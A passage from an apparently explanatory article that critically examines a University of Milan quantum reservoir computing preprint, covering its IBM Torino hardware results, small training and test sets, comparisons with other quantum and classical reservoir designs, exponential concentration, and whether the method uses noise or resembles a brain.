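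The researchers report that the network's memory improved drastically with a damping angle of 0.6. Pair averages also helped, as they had in simulation. With an angle of 0.8, the network gave results the researchers call good up to NARMA-5, but its predictions deteriorated at NARMA-8. They attribute the decline to other noise in the machine, including dephasing and depolarising noise. Dephasing is unlikely to be the main cause in this circuit, because a full measurement soon after each input removes the same information.

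The damped circuit did better even though its extra gates created more opportunities for error, which strengthens the result. A run with the ancilla gates included but their angle set to zero would have been a better comparison, because the two circuits would have differed only in their damping. The team doesn't report memory at 0.8 or NARMA at 0.6, so it isn't clear how much the hardware results depend on the angle.

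The preprint shows the hardware predictions as graphs, and its text gives no error scores. For NARMA-5, it is therefore unclear whether the network predicted the target better than a constant value would. With the published inputs and the standard NARMA formula, the target stays between about 0.15 and 0.16 after the washout, so a prediction can look close to it without following its small movements.

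The readout may also have given the damped circuit an advantage unrelated to memory. Yasuda and colleagues include a constant term in their regression, which lets the readout set the average level of its output, but the Milan formula has no such term. Damped qubits settle at a nonzero average that can serve the same purpose, whereas the readings of undamped qubits drift towards zero, and so does the prediction. Unless the team's code adds a constant, part of the NARMA improvement could come from matching the target's average level. The memory score is less sensitive to this because it ignores any constant difference between output and target.

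Ricci and colleagues say the algorithm can in principle process arbitrarily long series, well beyond the coherence time of the qubits. The Torino run hardly tests this, because its 80 steps, at 4.3 microseconds each, take about 0.34 milliseconds, less than twice the median relaxation time.

### Ten steps for training or for testing

According to the preprint, the Torino series has 80 steps, with 20 for the washout and 50 for the test, which leaves ten for training. A readout with single and pair averages has 28 weights. Ten training steps couldn't determine them, because the matrix $H^TH$ in the least-squares formula would have no inverse.

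The paper's main text probably swaps the lengths of the training and test sets. For the simulations, it gives 130 steps as the length of the test set, but an appendix gives 130 as the length of the training set. If the lengths for the hardware runs are also swapped, the team trained on 50 steps and tested on ten.

Fifty training steps are still very few for fitting 28 weights. If the signals behaved like independent random numbers, errors in the fitted weights would make the squared prediction error about 2.3 times as large as with ideal weights. With the 130 training steps used in the simulations, the factor would be 1.3. With triple averages, the readout would have 63 weights, more than the 50 training steps.

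Ten test steps are also too few to measure memory reliably. Two unrelated random series of that length have an average squared correlation of 0.11, and smooth series can easily have a much higher one by chance. The shortest cycle in the Milan input lasts about 20 steps, twice the length of the test. Over the ten test steps at the end of the run, the input rises from about −0.02 to 0.02 and then falls back towards zero. The NARMA-5 target falls from about 0.158 to 0.151 during the first half of the test and then stays almost level.

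The mismatch between the stated number of shots and the listed batches matters less, because having 7,200 shots instead of 10,800 would raise the largest random error of an average from 0.010 to 0.012.

The five repetitions don't make up for the short test, because they all use the same benchmark input. The graphs show the average of the five predictions, which removes some of the random error present in a single run.

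Longer tests were possible on IBM's machines. Franceschetto and colleagues used 1,000 random inputs for a memory task and 1,952 values for a forecasting task, and kept 30% of each for testing, or about 300 and 586 steps. They used 10,000 shots and ten randomly chosen reservoirs. Longer tests can detect weaker memory. With 200 steps, Yasuda and colleagues had to discard any capacity below 0.14 as indistinguishable from chance. Using 1,000 steps lowered that threshold to 0.021 and let them detect memory at longer delays.

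The Milan team attributes its short series to the limits of IBM's cloud service, and Monzani and colleagues also mention cost. The Torino results are a small demonstration. The improvement in memory agrees with the theory and the simulations, but the size of that improvement on hardware is still uncertain.

### Error mitigation and access to the data

Neither Milan preprint reports using error mitigation in its hardware runs. Leaving readout errors uncorrected probably matters little. If a machine misreads 2.4% of zeros and 2.4% of ones, every single-qubit average shrinks by about 5%, and the regression can compensate with larger weights. Misreading a qubit doesn't affect the damping either, because the ancilla copies the qubit itself, not the recorded result. Gate errors are more serious because they change the state that later steps depend on.

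Standard ways of reducing these errors can conflict with a reservoir that needs native damping. Dynamical decoupling flips idle qubits back and forth so that some unwanted effects cancel. But while a qubit is flipped, damping pushes it towards a state that becomes 1 when it is flipped back, which weakens the useful bias towards 0. Pauli twirling inserts random gates that turn the noise into a mixture of random flips, which is unital. The experiments in *Measurement-based Simulation* used both methods on Torino.

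Induced damping should avoid much of this conflict because the circuit's own gates produce the useful effect, so a team could suppress the machine's noise and keep the damping at the chosen strength. This may be the algorithm's most practical advantage over native noise, but the Torino experiment didn't test it. For their own reservoir, Franceschetto and colleagues did use dynamical decoupling, along with a compilation method that shortens the circuit. On the forecasting task, the hardware results came very close to those of their simulation.

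Franceschetto and colleagues have also published their data and code. The Milan team offers its own for the Torino experiment on reasonable request. If these files were public, other researchers could see how the team divided the 80 steps, how many shots it took, whether it rescaled the inputs and whether the readout included a constant. They could also calculate the missing NARMA scores from the existing recordings.

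## How it compares with other quantum designs and ordinary computers

The Milan algorithm forgets old inputs by pushing each qubit partway back to 0 after every reading, which needs an ancilla and usually a reset each time. Other groups use different forgetting methods, several of which need no ancillas.

### Random resets

In *Temporal Information Processing on Noisy Quantum Computers* (2020), Chen, Nurdin and Yamamoto introduced the type of reservoir that Molteni and colleagues later tuned. At every step, the computer chooses at random what to do with the whole register. For an input $u$ between 0 and 1 and a reset rate $\epsilon$, it

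- applies a fixed circuit $U_0$ with probability $(1-\epsilon)u$,
- applies another fixed circuit $U_1$ with probability $(1-\epsilon)(1-u)$, or
- resets every qubit with probability $\epsilon$.

The input changes only the odds, so it shows up in averages over many runs. A run can carry a trace of an old input only if no reset has happened since, and the chance of $d$ steps without a reset is $(1-\epsilon)^d$. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the best rate for memory, 3% of runs go five steps without a reset and 0.1% go ten. In the one-qubit model of the Milan damping, up to 44% of a trace survives five steps and up to 19% survives ten.

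Molteni and colleagues found that memory grew roughly in proportion to the number of qubits as they increased it from three to seven. With a well-chosen reset rate, errors were as little as a fifth of those in earlier work on the same tasks. One task was to predict the sideways slip of a simplified aircraft from its rudder angle. The method needs no ancillas if the computer makes the random choices in advance and builds a separate circuit for each run.

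Fry and colleagues also use random resets, but they reset qubits individually. A classical random number generator determines when to reset a qubit, so their design has no ancilla either.

The same method would work in the Milan circuit. If the computer flips each qubit that reads 1 with a probability of 0.152, the effect on average is exactly that of ideal amplitude damping at this strength. Like a rotation controlled by the measurement result, this needs no ancilla, though the reservoir would lose the superposition that helps it tell positive inputs from negative ones. The damping would be just as adjustable, so controlling it doesn't require the ancilla.

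### Hidden qubits and tunable losses

The design by Hu, Khan and colleagues also needs no ancillas, but it keeps its memory in hidden qubits, which give no readings. If the computer measures only four of seven qubits, the readout can use at most 15 different products, compared with 127 when all seven are measured.

How fast the reservoir's memory fades depends on both how many qubits the computer resets and how strongly the gates couple them to the rest, so there is also no single setting for it. Morguí-Sancho and colleagues give an example of a coupling that fails. If each measured qubit does nothing except read one hidden qubit through a CNOT, the hidden qubits undergo only phase damping and end up in the maximally mixed state.

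*Dissipation as a resource for Quantum Reservoir Computing* (2022) proposes networks of interacting spins that lose energy continuously at an adjustable rate. This is the design most similar to Milan's. It needs no ancillas or resets on hardware with adjustable losses, but a gate-based machine such as IBM's has to simulate those losses.

For a register of seven qubits, the designs compare as follows:

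| Design | Extra qubits | Resets per step | Control over memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resets of the whole register | None | 3.5 on average at $\epsilon = 0.5$ | Reset rate |
| Random resets of single qubits | None | About 1 on average at a rate of 15.2% | Reset rate, separately for each qubit if desired |
| Hidden qubits | None, but some qubits give no readings | One per measured qubit | Number of measured qubits and choice of gates |
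| Tunable losses | None on suitable hardware | None | Rate of energy loss |
| Induced damping (Milan) | 1 to 7, or more to avoid resets | 7 if the ancillas are reused | Rotation angle |

### When the measurement does the damping

Morguí-Sancho and colleagues describe most of these designs in one framework. A computer can make any measurement of a qubit indirectly, by coupling the qubit to a fresh ancilla and measuring the ancilla. The coupling determines how much the measurement reveals and how it disturbs the qubit.

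If the rest of the circuit is unital, the measurement has to supply the non-unital part. The full measurement in the Milan circuit can't do this, which is why the circuit needs a separate damping gate. Morguí-Sancho and colleagues analyse a measurement that damps the qubit as it reads it. A controlled rotation acts from the qubit to the ancilla, and a CNOT acts back from the ancilla to the qubit. With the qubit written first, state $|0,0\rangle$ stays as it is, and

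$$|1,0\rangle \;\to\; \cos\tfrac{\theta}{2}\,|1,0\rangle + \sin\tfrac{\theta}{2}\,|0,1\rangle$$

The ancilla reads 1 only when the qubit has dropped from 1 to 0. This method uses as many ancillas and two-qubit gates as the Milan damping, but the computer never measures the reservoir qubits directly, so they keep more of their superpositions between steps.

One drawback is that measuring the ancilla seldom gives 1, so each shot provides less information. For a qubit whose average is near zero, the formula in the paper's appendix gives an error 3.5 times that of a full measurement at $\theta = 0.8$, so matching its precision would take 12 times as many shots.

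Their theory also explains why repeatedly rotating and measuring a qubit erases the effect of its starting state, even though neither step alone is strictly contractive. Two successive steps are strictly contractive together if and only if no two distinct states stay the same distance apart through both. A full measurement leaves only differences along the vertical axis of the Bloch sphere. The next rotation normally tilts these differences away from that axis, and the next measurement then shortens them.

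The group compared several kinds of measurement in simulations of five qubits, with 1,000 random inputs for training and 1,000 for testing. The reservoir in this comparison overwrote one qubit with the new input at every step, so it could forget earlier inputs even without measurement. Full measurement of all qubits was best for recalling inputs from one or two steps ago, outperforming even an idealised reservoir that measurement doesn't disturb. Weak measurement, which disturbs the qubits less, was best for older inputs. Measuring and resetting four of the five qubits was worst throughout, so hidden-qubit designs, which use no ancillas, may be less accurate.

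This ranking depends on the number of shots. Weak measurement overtook full measurement only above about 100,000 shots for inputs from four steps ago, and only above about 10 million for total memory. The Milan team used fewer shots than either threshold. Its reservoir is different, so the thresholds may not apply exactly, but full measurement looks like a sensible choice for it.

### Ancillas for reading the memory

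Franceschetto and colleagues cite the Milan article among related designs that use ancillas, but their own ancillas have nothing to do with forgetting. They use amplitude encoding, the method of the original 2017 proposal. At each step, the computer measures one input qubit, resets it and prepares it in the state

$$\sqrt{1-s}\,|0\rangle + \sqrt{s}\,|1\rangle$$

where $s$ is the new input. The qubit then interacts with five memory qubits. Because each new input replaces the old state of the input qubit, some information leaves the reservoir at every step, and no further damping is necessary.

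The ancillas let the computer measure the memory qubits while disturbing them less. For the memory test, the group chose a measurement strength that preserves 97% of a memory qubit's superposition. The ancilla's average is then only 25% of the memory qubit's, so reaching the same precision takes about 16 times as many shots as with a full measurement. For forecasting a chaotic series, a nearly full measurement that preserves only 12% of the superposition worked better.

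The group compared its machine only with simulations of the same reservoir. On IBM hardware, the memory scores started to fall below the simulated ones for inputs from about five steps earlier. Without the ancillas, the reservoir would still forget old inputs as it should, but the computer could read only the input qubit.

### The same tasks on an ordinary computer

A pure state of seven qubits has $2^7 = 128$ amplitudes, which take up about 2 kilobytes. Ricci and colleagues ran their simulations on a workstation with 36 processor cores and 128 gigabytes of memory, enough to store the amplitudes of about 32 qubits.

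The CNOT version, the one they ran on Torino, is easier still for an ordinary computer, which can calculate its averages directly, without random numbers, by tracking the probabilities of the 128 possible readings. Each step takes about 1,800 multiplications, so a series of 80 inputs takes about 143,000. A laptop can do this in well under a second, and the result has no shot noise. The Torino run took about a minute and gave averages with random errors of up to 0.01.

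An ordinary computer doesn't have to simulate a quantum circuit to attempt the same task, so a fairer test would be to run the task on an ordinary echo state network with a similar number of signals. The main text of the Milan preprint has no such comparison.

Molteni and colleagues mention one comparison, from the original 2017 proposal, which they say suggested that five qubits could have more memory than an ordinary echo state network with 500 nodes. This can't be true of every such network. If 500 nodes pass the input along a chain, they hold the last 500 inputs perfectly, the most that 500 signals can hold. Five qubits that each provide one average measurement per step can't recover more than the equivalent of five inputs. Reading the qubits several times per step raises that limit, but the claim still depends on which ordinary network is used and how well it is tuned.

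The Milan memory test is easy for an ordinary computer, since a program that stores the current input and the previous 20 would get a perfect score at every delay tested. NARMA also requires multiplying inputs, but this is easy too because any eight successive values of the smooth Milan input determine all the others. The product of any two inputs, however old, is a weighted sum of the 36 pairwise products of the latest eight inputs, including their squares.

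The NARMA-5 target stays so close to 0.15 that its nonlinear term is almost linear, so the target is approximately a constant plus a weighted sum of products of past inputs. A regression on those 36 products and a constant, without a reservoir, can follow the target to within about 1% of its variation, before rounding errors. These errors are smaller if the eight stored inputs are several steps apart. The regression uses 37 weights, compared with 63 in the largest standard Milan readout.

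This regression uses the predictability of the input and prior knowledge that the task involves products of two inputs. A reservoir is meant to work without such knowledge. But if a small ordinary program can do this well on a benchmark, a good score on it is not evidence of a quantum advantage.

### Why larger reservoirs may need too many shots

An advantage would have to come from circuits that ordinary computers can't simulate, which means many more than seven qubits. But as the number of qubits grows, the averages can become exponentially close to a fixed value that doesn't depend on the input, a problem called exponential concentration. Detecting the remaining differences then takes exponentially many shots.

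Xiong, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Role of scrambling and noise in temporal information processing with quantum systems*, calculate this effect for reservoirs that scramble information as thoroughly as a random quantum operation would. In their model, each step replaces the state of $n_a$ input qubits and leaves $n_h$ hidden qubits alone. For the average of a single-qubit measurement or a product of several, the variance across randomly chosen reservoirs approaches

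$$\mathrm{Var}\,\langle O\rangle \approx \frac{1}{2^{\,n_a+2n_h}}$$

With one input qubit and six hidden ones, the averages typically differ from zero by about 0.011, which is close to the random error of 8,000 shots. With 20 hidden qubits, the difference is about 0.0000007, and reducing the random error to that level would take about 2 trillion shots, or about 400 years at the pace of the Torino run.

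The regression still produces weights in this situation, but it fits them to random errors, so the predictions on new data hardly depend on the input. Once the averages have settled, running the reservoir for more steps doesn't shrink them further, but the trace of any old input fades with both time and the number of qubits.

Real reservoirs don't scramble this thoroughly. In simulations of interacting spins, Xiong and colleagues found strong concentration when the spins behaved chaotically and had enough time to interact between inputs. Strong disorder, which keeps information from spreading, largely prevented concentration, as did short interaction times. Circuits whose depth grew only with the logarithm of the number of qubits also avoided it. Reservoirs at the edge of chaos, where earlier studies of small systems had found the best performance, showed much less concentration than chaotic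 ones.

Sannia, Giorgi and Zambrini (2025), in *Exponential concentration and symmetries in Quantum Reservoir Computing*, propose symmetries as a remedy. A symmetry means that the reservoir's own dynamics conserve some quantity, such as the total of all the qubits' $Z$ values. Scrambling can't hide information stored in a conserved quantity, and they prove that a fully scrambling reservoir needs a symmetry to stay efficient. They also simulated spins in a strong magnetic field, which nearly conserves that total. As they added qubits, the $Z$ averages kept responding to the input, while the $X$ and $Y$ averages shrank exponentially. But the $Z$ averages of different qubits became more alike, so extra qubits supplied few new signals.

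The number of shots needed also depends on which measurement statistics the readout keeps. In *Task-Resolved Fisher Spectroscopy for Quantum Reservoir Computing*, Peng (2026) simulated a reservoir of five spins in which information about products of four past inputs moved into correlations among many spins. A readout limited to averages of a few spins at a time could need orders of magnitude more shots to recover that information. The Milan readout could add higher products computed from its stored bits, but at the risk of overfitting.

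### Whether damping prevents concentration

Xiong and colleagues leave this question open for deliberately added damping. They do prove a result for random circuits with local noise, including non-unital noise, after every layer. If the circuit's depth grows at least in proportion to the number of qubits, the influence of an early input falls exponentially with the number of qubits multiplied by the number of steps. A larger reservoir of this kind therefore loses early inputs faster, possibly before the task has used them.

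The Milan circuit isn't random, and for the CNOT version without machine noise its regular structure gives a direct answer. Because multiplying two neighbouring readings undoes the CNOT between them, their product after the input $x_t$, averaged over shots, is

$$\langle Z_{i-1}Z_i\rangle_t = a(x_t) + b(x_t)\,\langle Z_i\rangle_{t-1}$$

with

$$a(x) = \frac{\cos x-\cos(x+\vartheta)}{2}, \qquad b(x) = \frac{\cos x+\cos(x+\vartheta)}{2}$$

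The single-qubit averages shrink along the chain. Each CNOT passes on the flips of all earlier qubits, so the reading of qubit $i$ combines $i$ uncertain flips. For a constant input of 0.5 and $\vartheta = 0.8$, its average can't exceed $0.88^i$, which is 0.40 for the seventh qubit and about 0.0015 for the fiftieth. The decline is slower for smaller inputs.

Far along the chain, $\langle Z_i\rangle$ is almost zero, but the pair average settles at $a(x_t)$. This is 0.31 for an input of 0.5 and 0.25 for an input of 0.3, no matter how long the chain is. Without damping, $\vartheta$ is zero, so $a$ is zero too and the signal vanishes.

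These neighbouring pairs reflect only the newest input, but qubits two places apart also carry a trace of the one before:

$$\langle Z_{i-2}Z_i\rangle_t \approx a(x_t)^2 + b(x_t)^2\,a(x_{t-1})$$

Qubit pairs that are further apart respond to earlier inputs. Damping therefore protects some useful signals from exponential concentration in this circuit. However, far along the chain, all pairs with the same spacing have the same average. Adding qubits therefore reduces the random error by giving more copies of a signal, but it adds few new signals. An ordinary computer can also simulate this circuit at any length with little computation. These shortcuts don't apply to the Toffoli version, and the preprint's tests with up to seven qubits are too small to show how its signals scale.

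### Damping can make simulation easier

Research on random circuits has found a similar trade-off. According to *Noise-induced shallow circuits and absence of barren plateaus* (2024), non-unital noise stops the averages of local measurements from concentrating, however deep the circuit is. *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (2023) describes the noise as effectively resetting the qubits after each layer, so that only the last few layers affect the result. The number of these layers grows with the logarithm of the number of qubits.

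This helps the signal, but it also means that an ordinary computer can leave out most of the circuit when simulating it. *Simulating quantum circuits with arbitrary local noise using Pauli Propagation* (2025) gives an efficient method for calculating averages in typical random circuits with any local non-unital noise of constant strength. *Efficient simulation of noisy IQP circuits with amplitude-damping noise* (2026) covers circuits whose gates all commute with one another. For these, an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate individual readings as well as averages, even if the gates aren't random.

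No method of this kind is likely to work for every damped circuit. Shtanko and Sharma showed that some circuits can use non-unital noise to carry out a noiseless quantum computation, so a method that efficiently simulated all damped circuits would let ordinary computers do everything quantum computers can.

These theorems don't cover the Milan circuit with Toffoli gates, because its gates are neither random nor all commuting, and the damping acts once per input instead of after every layer. But a larger version would have to balance having enough damping to keep its signals measurable against the need for its gates to create correlations that an ordinary computer can't reproduce from the last few operations.

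### Larger experiments and quantum data

Yasuda and colleagues got no improvement from using more qubits on IBM's machines. Other groups use quite different hardware. Peng lists superconducting reservoirs that process microwave signals and a reservoir of correlated spins that makes real-world forecasts. Such systems use their natural dynamics as the reservoir, which avoids the long gate sequences that add errors on IBM's machines.

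Xiong and colleagues think small reservoirs are more promising for data that are already quantum, such as the states of a material or the output of another quantum device. Before an ordinary computer can analyse such a state, researchers have to reconstruct it from measurements on many copies, and the number of copies needed rises steeply with the size of the system. A quantum reservoir can take in the state directly, which might avoid many of those measurements even with a modest number of qubits. The Milan circuit takes in only ordinary numbers, as rotation angles, so it would need a different input stage to process quantum data.

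## Whether the system uses noise and resembles a brain

The University of Milan defines noise as an uncontrolled interaction between the qubits and their surroundings. By that definition, the published algorithm doesn't use noise, because the team controls the damping. Ricci and colleagues call the method noise-independent.

An algorithm that exploited background noise would fail on a perfect quantum computer, because nothing would pull its qubits back from the maximally mixed state, whereas the Milan algorithm would work at least as well there as on today's hardware. Ricci and colleagues present this as an advantage over the earlier methods and recommend the algorithm for future fault-tolerant computers, which correct their own errors.

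### The case for calling it noise

The university's description fits the first of the two papers. When Monzani and colleagues ran their network on IBM's Brisbane machine, the hardware's own noise was the only source of damping. They also concluded from their simulations that users should concentrate on reducing dephasing and readout errors, and leave energy loss uncorrected. Following that advice would mean using background noise in the ordinary sense. The release conflates the two papers only in its opening summary and separates them further down.

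Another argument for calling the circuit's damping "noise" comes from physics. Natural amplitude damping happens because a qubit loses energy to surroundings that nobody measures. In the Milan circuit, the ancilla takes the place of the surroundings, and the reset discards its state. Apart from the leftover superposition, someone who could see only the reservoir qubit couldn't tell this from natural damping of the same strength.

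"Dissipation" better describes what the two have in common. *Non-Markovian dissipation as a resource for quantum reservoir computing* (2026), a preprint that cites both Milan papers, uses the word in its title. In non-Markovian dissipation, the surroundings can return some of the information they have absorbed. The reset prevents the Milan ancillas from doing this. The algorithm imitates one kind of noise but does not exploit background noise.

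### Forgetting without randomness

The word "noise" also suggests that randomness does the useful work. The one-qubit model makes it possible to check. Let $m$ be the qubit's average reading. Suppose that after each measurement the computer flips the qubit with probability $q$, whatever its value. This is a purely random disturbance with no preferred direction, and it changes the average to

$$m' = (1-2q)\,m$$

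Ideal damping of strength $g$ changes $m$ to $(1-g)\,m + g$. Random flips with probability $q$ erase the past at exactly the same rate when $q$ is half of $g$. At the best damping strength in the Milan simulations, 15.2%, the matching flip probability is 7.6%. Damping helps because, unlike random flips, it also pushes $m$ in one direction by adding the constant $g$, which the next input can act on.

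Chance decides whether a particular qubit falls from 1 to 0 in a particular shot. But the predictions depend on averages over many shots, and averaging removes this randomness. Ricci and colleagues chose 50,000 shots for their simulations because they considered this enough to treat the averages as deterministic.

Prati says in the release that noise helps by clearing out information that has become too old. This describes fading memory, which the network needs. But Monzani and colleagues compared the three kinds of noise and concluded that fading memory alone can't explain the benefit.

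Measurement makes the circuit forget old inputs even without damping. In the one-qubit model, each step multiplies the trace of an old input by $(1-g)\cos x$. The cosine comes from rotating and measuring the qubit. For an input angle of 0.1, the cosine is 0.995, so damping causes nearly all the forgetting. For an angle of 1, the cosine is 0.54, and measurement causes about four-fifths of the forgetting. Prati's account therefore fits small inputs much better than large ones.

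In an ordinary echo state network, forgetting needs no randomness at all. Jaeger (2001), in *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, gave the basic update rule, which without feedback from the output is

$$x(n+1) = \tanh\big(W^{\mathrm{in}}u(n+1) + W x(n)\big)$$

where $x$ is the list of node values, $u$ the input, and the matrices $W^{\mathrm{in}}$ and $W$ hold fixed weights. If the largest singular value of $W$, the most by which it can stretch any vector, is below 1, the update is strictly contractive, so the network forgets its starting state. For the two-node network in the introduction this value is 0.5, so ten steps reduce any initial difference to less than a thousandth.

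Inputs can also cause forgetting. Jaeger's example is a single node with an internal weight of 2 and no randomness. With no input, it settles near +0.96 or −0.96, depending on its starting value. With inputs between 3 and 4, it loses all trace of that value.

Jaeger found noise useful during training. He taught a network of 400 nodes to repeat a 48-note version of "The House of the Rising Sun". At first, the network fitted the training data perfectly but drifted into a different pattern when it ran on its own. It had passed through only 48 distinct states, too few to determine 400 weights, so many solutions fitted the data, and the regression produced an unstable one. Adding random numbers of up to 0.001 to the feedback during training produced a stable melody. Noise ten times larger or a thousand times smaller also worked.

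Jaeger had no rigorous explanation for this. *The Asymptotic Performance of Linear Echo State Neural Networks* quotes a similar recommendation, that injecting noise during training "works wonders" for reasons not clearly understood. It then derives the training and test errors of large linear networks with a given amount of internal noise. Here the noise helps the regression choose better weights but doesn't supply the network's memory.

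### Where the brain comparison comes from

Reservoir computing is linked to neuroscience mainly through the liquid state machine. In 2002, Maass, Natschläger and Markram, in *Real-Time Computing Without Stable States*, asked how small circuits in the brain's cortex could process constantly changing input. They compared such a circuit to a liquid into which someone drops pebbles. The ripples at any moment carry information about the latest pebble and other recent ones, and they die away by themselves. A separate set of readout neurons learns to interpret the ripples.

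They tested the idea on a simulated column of 135 spiking neurons, which communicate by brief pulses. In one experiment, the input was a one-second train of pulses in four segments, each a distorted copy of one of two templates. At the end of the train, four readouts had to identify which template each segment came from. The circuit still held information about pulses that had arrived several hundred milliseconds earlier. Much of this memory depended on dynamic synapses, connections whose strength varies with recent activity. With fixed synapses, the readouts did significantly worse on every segment except the last.

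The noise in this experiment was random shifts in the timing of the pulses, which the readouts had to tolerate. This supports Prati's remark that neurons work well amid disturbance, but not the idea that noise produces the fading memory, which in this model comes from the natural decay of activity. Maass and colleagues suggest that when a brain responds differently to the same stimulus, the variation may be a trace of earlier inputs rather than noise.

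Prati may have been thinking of other models. Ricci and colleagues mention that some of the team had previously used noise in Boltzmann machines, whose units switch at random by design. But the release describes an "echo" type of AI with fading memory, which is Jaeger's network.

Jaeger described his own perspective as mainly that of mathematics and engineering, and pointed to the liquid state machine as the independent, biological version of the idea. Maass and colleagues likewise credit him with discovering similar ideas independently. They trace special cases back to two papers from 1995, one of them a model of learning in the connections between the cortex and the striatum, a deeper part of the brain. Jaeger and Haas (2004), in *Harnessing nonlinearity*, noted the resemblance to a proposed learning mechanism in biological brains. The Milan circuit descends from the engineering side of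 this family:

| | Liquid state machine | Echo state network | Milan circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Varied spiking neurons | Artificial neurons with continuous values | Qubits with identical rotations and damping |
| Time | Continuous | Discrete steps | Discrete steps |
| Connections | Loops of dynamic synapses | Loops with fixed weights | Fixed gates along a chain |
| Why old inputs fade | Activity decays | The update rule brings states together | Measurement and induced damping |
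| What training changes | Readout synapses | Readout weights | Readout weights |

Like the liquid state machine, the Milan reservoir has no learning inside it. Both differ from a brain, since synapses within a real circuit probably learn, as Maass and colleagues acknowledge.

Other differences are larger. The Milan circuit has no spikes and no synapses that adapt to recent activity. Maass and colleagues report that recurrent loops use as many as 80% of the synapses in a column of cortex, and their simulated column performed poorly without recurrent connections. In the CNOT version of the Milan circuit, a qubit's reading depends on its own past and on the qubits before it in the chain, but never on those after it. The liquid state machine also benefits from many kinds of neuron and synapse, whereas the Milan qubits differ only in position.

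The university says that the brain inspired the system and that the system imitates the brain. The first claim is fair, given the history, but the second is fair only if it means no more than that the system forgets gradually and has a trained readout. The comparison better suits the other branch of the PhysiComp project, which works with artificial spiking neurons on chips.

### Digit recognition with random measurements

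Randomness can improve a different kind of quantum neural network. Lakhdar-Hamina, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking a Tunable Quantum Neural Network on Trapped-Ion and Superconducting Hardware*, tested this on handwritten digits. *Physical Review Letters* published the study on 22 July 2026, according to the University of Maryland, where most of the team worked.

Each artificial neuron in the network is a qubit whose measurement gives +1 or −1. In the ordinary version, a neuron outputs the sign of $s$, the weighted sum of its inputs. The quantum version adds a setting $a$. If $s$ is at least $a$ in size, the output is still certain. If it is smaller, the qubit rotates only partway, and the rotation formula gives

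$$P(+1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1+\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi s}{2a}\right)\right]$$

At $a = 0.5$, a neuron with $s = 0.4$ gives +1 in 98% of runs, while one with $s = 0.1$ does so in only 65%. The randomness therefore mainly affects neurons with $s$ close to zero.

The team trained the network on an ordinary computer, then ran each of 55 test images ten times on IBM's hardware and took the most common answer. Accuracy was highest near $a = 0.5$, where it exceeded that of the network without randomness. At very large values of $a$, every neuron's output is as random as a coin toss, and accuracy falls to 10%, the same as guessing among ten digits. The evidence is modest because, with only 55 images, one more correct answer raises the score by almost two percentage points.

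Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues also tested one image that the ordinary network always misread. With the best amount of measurement randomness, IBM's machine identified it in about 90% of runs and a trapped-ion computer in nearly all of them. With the randomness set to zero, IBM's machine was still right about half the time and the trapped-ion machine 10% of the time. A machine without hardware errors would always have failed at that setting, so the errors must have produced the correct answers.

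This is a clearer case of useful background noise than anything in the published Milan algorithm, but the researchers chose an image that the noiseless network got wrong, so noise could only improve the result. When they added extra noisy gates, the trapped-ion machine did better on this image, while IBM's got steadily worse. The added noise brought no noticeable improvement on an image that the network already recognised.

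The digit network relies on random differences between runs, which let it move away from a wrong answer for an image, and ten runs are enough for a vote. The Milan readout instead averages over thousands of shots to remove such differences, and damping has to counteract the randomness of measurement. The digit network also processes each image separately, so it does not need to forget earlier inputs.

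### The proposed applications

The university says the method can analyse very long sequences, but the longest series in the preprint has 2,000 values in simulation and 80 on hardware. Ricci and colleagues mention only broad uses for quantum reservoir computing, such as forecasting chaotic systems, detecting anomalies and classifying data.

Of the university's proposed applications, forecasting the load on power grids is probably the closest match to the tests, because the load is a single number that rises and falls in fairly regular cycles. The Torino run and its processing took about six minutes, which would also be acceptable for an hourly forecast. Memory would be a harder problem, because in the one-qubit model with the best damping from the simulations, at most 2% of an input's trace remains after 24 steps. With hourly data, almost nothing of the previous day would be left.

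Reducing the damping to 2.9% per step would preserve up to half of the trace for a day. The machine's background noise would be an obstacle to preserving half for a week, or 168 steps, because that would require damping of about 0.4% per step, which is less than the hardware's own. Torino's native rate with the damping gates in place is an estimated 2.3% per step, so only 2% of the trace would remain after a week even if the team added no damping.

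Financial series would test the method differently from the NARMA targets, which follow exactly from the inputs. Price changes are mostly unpredictable, and a useful model would have to find a weak pattern in them that the random error of the quantum averages could easily hide. Six minutes would also be too long for trading that depends on changes within seconds.

Gene sequences consist of four chemical letters. Giving each letter its own rotation angle would make some letters more alike than others for no biological reason, though encoding them on separate qubits could avoid this. A more basic difficulty is that stretches of DNA that work together can lie many thousands of letters apart, and a reservoir with fading memory would lose the first long before it reached the second.

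The weather and the Mackey–Glass series are both chaotic, but the series has only one variable, and the network predicted it only one short step ahead. A digital twin of the Earth, a simulation that continually takes in new observations, has to track temperature, wind, humidity and many other variables at a vast number of places. The tested circuit takes in one number at a time and gives it to every qubit.

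Researchers have already used ordinary echo state networks on problems of this general kind. Jaeger and Haas used them to improve accuracy on a benchmark for predicting a chaotic series by a factor of 2,400 over earlier techniques, and also proposed using them in wireless communication.
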